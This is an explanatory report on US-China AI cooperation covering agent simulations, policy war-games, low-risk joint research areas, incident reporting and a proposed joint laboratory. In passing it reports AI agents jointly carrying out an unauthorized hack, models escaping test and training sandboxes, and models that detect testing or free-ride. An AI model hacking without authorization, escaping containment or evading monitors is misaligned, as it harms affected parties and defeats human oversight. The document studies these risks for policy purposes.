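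If five agents each catch 10 tons of fish from a lake holding 100 tons, the remaining 50 tons double to 100, so the agents can repeat this catch indefinitely. If each takes 15 tons, only 25 remain, which grow to 50, and a second catch of that size would empty the lake. Most of the 15 models that Piatti and colleagues tested destroyed the resource within the simulated year. Even the best model sustained it in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to each other, and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

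Those models are more than two years old, and newer ones are much better at planning ahead. But better reasoning doesn't always make an agent more cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) gave models the chance to contribute to a common fund. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 often free-rode on others' contributions, while some ordinary models cooperated consistently.

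*GT-HarmBench* (2026) gives models choices based on safety problems. In one, the model advises a defense minister whose country and its rival can each limit autonomous weapons or accelerate their development. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit. The scenario specifies each outcome in advance, and the minister's best result is to accelerate while the rival limits. It therefore tests how a model acts in a prisoner's dilemma, but not whether the real contest over such weapons is one.

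The most common mistake with these simulations is to treat the agents as substitutes for people. Language models are trained on text about the tragedy of the commons and the prisoner's dilemma, so they may recognize the game and give the textbook answer. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the choices of more than 200 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China with those of language models simulating the same discussions. The overall pattern of choices was similar, but the models differed from the experts on many particular actions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made little difference to its choices.

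Simulations are better evidence about AI agents themselves, which increasingly act for companies and could one day negotiate over shared resources. But more cooperation among agents isn't always good. In the Hugging Face incident, agents cooperated effectively on a hack that nobody had authorized.

### Policy exercises

In a policy exercise, people play governments and companies in an unfolding story. They can bargain, lie, steal secrets or start wars, which few formal models allow. An exercise can therefore reveal moves its designers hadn't thought of and show how one event leads to another.

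Intelligence Rising, which began in 2018, is the AI exercise with the longest published record. Four or more teams play states such as the United States and China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. A specialist in gathering expert judgments interviewed the three senior facilitators about what they had seen.

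The facilitators recalled that companies usually raced each other, stressing safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Companies tended to side with their home countries, which split the players into an American and a Chinese bloc. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. When one bloc fell behind, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Theft of model parameters or research secrets was among the most common events across all the games.

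Good endings almost always required players to coordinate despite strong reasons to compete. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach and usually came from governments taking charge of companies, through nationalization in China or partnerships with industry in the United States. Players often deceived each other even after agreeing. Over the years, the facilitators came to think rival powers would often have to guarantee each other's independence for an agreement to work, since a government that feared domination would have little reason to slow down.

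These observations can help identify problems that an agreement would have to solve, such as stolen models and hidden work, but they are poor evidence of how often such problems would occur. The designers built the game to resemble a race and to make participants aware of catastrophic risks, so it is unsurprising that players raced. The findings also rest on the memories of people who ran the exercise, not on a count of what happened in each game. And someone playing a Chinese leader may act on an outsider's idea of how Chinese leaders think.

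A simulated war over AI shows only that such a war is conceivable. The usual error is to treat it as a prediction, and players who have just watched the war break out may come away thinking it is likely. Organizers could learn more by running the same scenario many times and changing one rule, for example by giving half of the groups a reliable way to inspect each other's data centers. If those groups kept their agreements more often, that would be some evidence that inspection helps, at least among people like the participants.

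## Choosing research that rival countries can do together

A reliable way to inspect data centers would help any agreement to limit AI, and rival countries would trust it more if they had developed it together. Other joint projects would be riskier. Testing a rival's newest model for its ability to attack computer networks, for example, would teach both sides something about hacking. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares four areas of safety research by the risks that rivals would take in working on them together. It finds the least risk in verification methods and shared protocols.

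### Why rivals cooperate on strategic technology

Bucknall and colleagues take their reasons from earlier technologies. One reason is that some dangers are beyond any single country's control. The United States and China have agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency, and in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

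A country that leads in a technology may also give its rival a safety device, because the rival's accidents would hurt both countries. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union its basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarizes a study by Jeffrey Ding, who found that more complex devices were harder to share. Sharing them required close cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. By this reasoning, an AI safety method that can be explained on a page should be easier to share than one that engineers have to build into a rival's systems.

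Rivals also cooperate to become more predictable to each other. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let one another fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021, so even a working arrangement can end when relations worsen. Another reason to cooperate is to split costs. The American and Russian space agencies share the International Space Station, and rival powers are jointly paying for ITER, an experimental fusion reactor.

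In AI, scientists have cooperated more than governments have. In 2017, Chinese researchers overtook British researchers as the most frequent foreign co-authors of American AI safety researchers, and they still were in 2022, the last year with complete data. Most American AI safety papers had no foreign co-author.

### How cooperation can backfire

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks:

- Joint research may make the most advanced AI more dangerous.
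- It may help a rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It may expose secrets about other strategic technology, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure.
- It may create an opening for deliberate harm, for example if one partner hides a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, founded in 1998, shows how one project can both advance a field and strengthen a rival. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. Developers around the world adopted the design. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI.

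None of the paper's 22 authors gave a Chinese affiliation, so the list may reflect Western worries better than Chinese ones. Chinese officials might worry more about depending on American chips, or about inspections that let American spies into their data centers.

### Safety research that makes models more capable

Much safety research tries to make AI do what people want, which also makes it a better product. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give more answers like the ones people preferred. This makes harmful answers less common and the model more useful, so a rival that learned to do it better would gain a commercial advantage and perhaps a military one.

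Testing can have the same effect. To find out how dangerous a model could be, evaluators look for ways to get its best performance, which they call elicitation. One such technique, telling a model to think step by step, greatly improved results on many tasks, and developers later built it into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a score to aim for.

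A made-up example shows when sharing such work is still worthwhile. Suppose an AI catastrophe would do 100 units of harm to each of two racing countries, and a new safety method lowers the chance that a country's own developers cause one from 4% to 3%. The country that invents the method spares itself about 1 unit of expected harm by using it, and about 1 more by giving it to its rival, because the rival's accident would hurt both countries. Sharing is therefore worthwhile unless the method also strengthens the rival so much that the inventor's loss of relative power outweighs that second unit. An improvement in training might cause a loss that large, whereas an agreed definition of an AI accident would cause almost none.

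Some kinds of research do little to advance AI capabilities. Methods for confirming how much computing power a training run used do not improve the model, and neither do reviews of published research or general standards for protecting a model's parameters from theft. Bucknall and colleagues also think it is safer for rivals to evaluate the systems that monitor AI than to evaluate AI models directly. The rivals would still have to handle the results carefully, because a list of what a monitor misses would help anyone trying to evade it.

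Researchers from both countries can avoid some of the overlap by studying an open-weight model, so that neither side has to reveal its newest one. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the best open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. That is close enough for many experiments, but a safeguard that works on an open model may fail on a stronger one.

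### How the four areas compare

Bucknall and colleagues rated each area of research on each of the four risks.

| Area | Makes frontier AI more dangerous | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Creates openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
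| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification means confirming a claim that someone has already made. An investigator who only confirms that a developer trained a model on the data it named learns much less than one who works out what the data was, so a rival has less to exploit. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limited what observers could learn by allowing only certified sensors with a resolution set in advance.

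The remaining risks come mostly from building the tools. To make a device that records what a chip has done, engineers may need to know secrets of the chip's design, and a partner might build in a flaw that would later let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest designing devices that don't require detailed knowledge of the chip, developing them openly, and rewarding outsiders who find flaws.

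The ratings apply to research on verification. Inspections would be more intrusive, since a visitor to a data center might notice what security equipment it uses. But countries can do the research before they agree to any inspections. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. Their work helped the two governments settle how to verify a 1974 treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests, and the treaty came into force in 1990. Methods for checking limits on AI could be just as useful, since OpenAI's proposal for such limits did not say who would check compliance.

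Protocols are written procedures, such as what a developer should do when a model crosses a danger threshold. Writing them together reveals little if both sides already have the relevant knowledge, because the work is mostly agreeing on how to word it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for frontier risks have come to resemble American and British ones. It also reports that Chinese laboratories acknowledged the practice of testing for dangerous capabilities but had not adopted it systematically. A detailed protocol might therefore require one side to teach the other.

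Governments can also use standards to favor their own companies. Bucknall and colleagues cite telecommunications standards that Chinese companies promoted internationally and China then enforced on foreign firms, though they consider such abuse exceptional.

Infrastructure and evaluations are riskier because they involve machines and models. A computing cluster built for safety experiments can also train other models. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires people who know how such weapons work, and the tests could pass on that knowledge. But rivals could work together on safer projects in these areas, such as sharing general software for running tests or studying how often a model makes false statements.

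The ratings are the researchers' own judgments and leave out benefits. Protocols look safe partly because they produce little new knowledge, so a government that chose projects by risk alone could end up with few discoveries. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) and its 2026 successor also recommend some work on verification, standards and risk evaluation as "areas of mutual interest". Both documents took the idea from Bucknall and colleagues, so they don't provide independent support for it.

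### From a shared risk to a joint project

To choose a particular project, planners can work through four steps:

1. Pick a risk that would hurt both countries whichever one caused it.
2. Pick a research question whose answer would lower that risk if both countries knew it.
3. Check the project against the four cooperation risks.
4. Choose the form with the least contact that can still produce an answer.

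The second step excludes questions whose answers are worth more to a country that keeps them secret, such as how to break into a rival's AI systems. For the fourth step, it helps to distinguish coordination from collaboration, as Bucknall and colleagues do. In coordination, countries pursue agreed goals separately, and in collaboration they do the work together. The main options, from least contact to most, are:

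- scientists in each country publish their own results
- experts from both countries review the published evidence
- both countries agree on a procedure, and each applies it at home
- each country runs the same test on its own models, and the two compare results
- researchers from both countries use the same machines or get access to each other's models

A project that fails a check may still be worth saving if planners narrow the question or choose a form of cooperation that involves less contact. For example, a joint test of models' hacking abilities would expose too much, but two countries could still compare how they make sure a test gives the same result when repeated.

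### A worked example: reporting an escaped AI system

Suppose American and Chinese scientists want to work on loss of control over AI, which could harm both countries wherever it started. The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists research priorities for this risk, including tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, clear red lines for abilities that undermine human control, and ways to check the AI systems that supervise other AI systems.

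The scientists consider three questions. The first is whether each country's newest models can escape, but answering it would require access to secret models and the best elicitation methods. The second is how to train models that accept human oversight. The answer would be very valuable, but the training methods might also make models more useful, so it is better suited to separate research that each side publishes when it judges that to be safe. The third is which accidents the two governments should report to each other, and what the reports should say.

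The reporting question has an immediate use. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposal for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Days later, the two governments agreed on an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as announcing a channel for "SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council as announcing one for "AI incidents". The difference may be only verbal, since SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, but neither statement defined an incident.

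China and the United States have each had a borderline case. Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in August 2026, and an OpenAI agent escaped a training sandbox in September. A useful definition would settle whether such an escape counts if the system harms nobody outside the company.

The scientists then check the reporting project against the four risks.

| Cooperation risk | How it could arise | Change to the project |
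|---|---|---|
| More dangerous frontier AI | A definition adds nothing to any model's abilities | None needed |
| A rival catches up | A report explains how the system escaped, which teaches a technique | Leave the technique out of the required report |
| Exposed secrets | A report reveals which company has such a system and which networks are weak | Report only when the escape began, whether it continues, and how others can recognize and block the system |
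| An opening for harm | A government attacks through a flaw named in a report, or sends a false alarm | Withhold details of a flaw until it is repaired, and agree on how to question a report |

A rival would learn from even the shortened report that an accident had happened, so the reporting country has to give up some secrecy. That loss is small compared with the damage an escaped system could do if the other country mistook it for an attack.

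The scientists choose a paper exercise that needs no access to models. They write 30 fictional incidents, and a team in each country separately decides which ones its government should report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the American team would report 18 incidents and the Chinese team 15, and that they make the same decision in 21 cases. That is only six more than the average if the teams reported the same numbers of incidents but chose them at random. The teams would then discuss the nine disagreements, rewrite the definition, and try it on 30 new incidents.

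The decision is to go ahead with the project. Unofficial experts would draft and test the definition, and each government would then decide whether to adopt it. The experts would also publish it, so that other countries could use it and ask to receive the same warnings. A government could still hide an accident, and an escape that nobody noticed would still go unreported.

### Who takes part in joint research now

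Five forms of joint work on AI safety are already in use. The table shows who took part in the most recent rounds.

| Form | United States | China | Main product | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Researchers and companies, without government backing | A government nominee and researchers | A review of the evidence | No new experiments or policy advice |
| Singapore Consensus | Researchers and companies | Researchers, companies and a state think tank | A list of research priorities | No power to fund or require the research |
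| Joint tests by government institutes | A member of the network, but not listed in the latest two tests | Not a member | Better testing methods | Few models tested, and China absent |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Scientists on the panel, which the government opposed | Scientists on the panel | An assessment and a meeting of 170 countries | No formal route from the scientists to the negotiators |
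| Unofficial dialogues | Scientists | Scientists | Joint statements | No authority over governments or companies |

The International AI Safety Report lost American government support after its first edition. The United States and China both contributed to an interim version in 2024, and 33 governments backed the full report in 2025. Bengio and colleagues list China among the governments that nominated advisers for the 2026 edition, which the United States declined to back. The 18 companies named as reviewers of its drafts included American ones such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but no Chinese ones.

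The United States couldn't veto the contents by withdrawing, because the independent writers had full control of the text and the governments' nominees gave only technical feedback. By contrast, governments approve key summaries from the UN's climate panel line by line, which gives the findings more political weight but also gives governments more chance to weaken them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warns that a similar body for AI would be especially exposed to political pressure, since research on the risks of advanced AI is much less established than climate science. To avoid duplicating the work of the UN's scientific panel on AI, the 2026 report dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental damage.

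The Singapore Consensus brings together more of the companies that build frontier models. More than 100 people from 13 countries attended the May 2026 meeting. Contributors to the resulting document came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. A think tank under China's industry ministry also contributed, but the list of contributors includes no US government agency. The 2025 edition divided safety research into assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling systems in use. The 2026 edition added a fourth area, society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

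The document lists priorities but doesn't commit anyone to do the research. It also acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. More research will do little about companies that don't use those methods.

Joint testing is mostly limited to friendly countries. The United States founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its other members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American institute takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". China is unlikely to join while the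 United States describes its participation that way.

The network has run three joint tests. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) explains that the second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third tested AI agents in July 2025, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the results. In one part, testers gave two models about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including Mandarin, to see whether they would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud. The highest pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. An earlier test of ordinary conversations produced pass rates of about 99%, but it used different models and questions.

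The testers also learned that tests can easily mislead. AI judges disagreed with human graders in 23% to 28% of cases and were more lenient in most languages. In the hacking tests, agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low. The network has published these lessons, which would be as useful to China as to Britain. It withheld the models' names and focused on methods, which also made it easier for governments to share the results.

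In July 2026 the network completed its first guide for outside evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a companion article in which Canada's institute recommends being open about methods while withholding dangerous material, such as test questions about biological weapons. Rival countries could do the same if they ever ran tests together.

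The United Nations has the widest membership. In February 2026, over American opposition, the General Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel that includes American and Chinese scientists. The panel presented its first assessment in July at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which 170 countries attended. Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, and Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI led the dialogue's work on safety. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they complain that scientists and diplomats work separately. They call for a formal channel between the two groups before the next session in May, and for a fund to help poorer countries attend. An incident definition drafted by American and Chinese experts could reach other governments through such a channel.

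Unofficial dialogues, such as the one that produced the Venice statement, let scientists discuss subjects that officials avoid. Participants can't make promises for a government or give outsiders access to a company's models, but they are well placed to draft definitions and propose experiments. Participants in Venice recommended joint work on verification.

American and Chinese officials negotiate on AI in their own talks, but joint research between the two countries happens mainly through scientists and companies. They mostly review evidence and agree on priorities, and none of the five forms is set up to build verification tools. As a first step, scientists from each country could try to confirm how much computing power the other had used to train a small, harmless model, in an experiment similar to the 1988 one.

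### The proposal for a joint US-China laboratory

Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, go much further in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025). They propose that the U.S. and Chinese governments jointly back the world's best AI lab, created by merging leading companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and suggest calling it OpenSeek.

They reason that an AI race is dangerous even before anyone wins, because a country that is falling behind may attack while it still can. Disarmament is a poor remedy because giving up advanced AI also means giving up new medicines and economic growth, whereas a country that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools. But several countries can use the same model at once, so a leader could remove its rival's disadvantage by handing over a copy, which would cost almost nothing.

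A promise to share models would be hard to believe, because either country could secretly develop a better model and share an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib think the joint laboratory would solve this problem as long as it stayed ahead of everyone else, since both countries would then know they had the best model. Each country would get a version adapted to its own political system. They would also divide the computing power used to run the models roughly equally, since the same model is worth much less to a country that can run only a ten-thousandth as many copies.

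The main objection is that neither government would trust the other with its best technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) finds it unlikely that a joint project among the United States and its allies would invite adversaries, because the models would be strategically important and carry serious security risks. The project would instead continue to restrict chips to keep China from the frontier. It could also become the main body for monitoring frontier AI, much as American and Russian inspectors checked each other's nuclear forces. American policy has stayed closer to this approach, as the tighter chip restrictions of November 2026 show.

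A joint laboratory is about the riskiest form of cooperation by the four checks, because it would exist to advance frontier AI and its staff would see each country's most valuable methods. Goldstein and Salib could reply that the plan is meant to help the rival keep up, so this shouldn't count against it. That is a fair answer if both governments would rather be equal than race, but a government that expects to win would disagree.

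The plan also doesn't fully prevent secret development. Either country could take the joint laboratory's latest model and improve it in a hidden project, which would need only a small advance to pull ahead. To prevent this, each country would have to monitor the other's large data centers. If they could do that reliably, they could also enforce a simpler agreement, such as a limit on training, without merging their best companies. Delays are a more practical difficulty. A fusion project like ITER can survive a nine-year delay, but a joint AI laboratory that fell even one year behind private companies would no longer give either country a reason to stop racing.

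The two countries could try a smaller laboratory that worked only on safety. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* points out that such a project might struggle to get access to advanced models and could draw safety researchers away from the companies that build them. Open-weight models would solve part of the access problem, and researchers could take part without leaving their jobs. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a shared computing cluster could also be used to test tools that verify how people use computing power. The two governments would then learn whether the tools worked before they had to rely on them.
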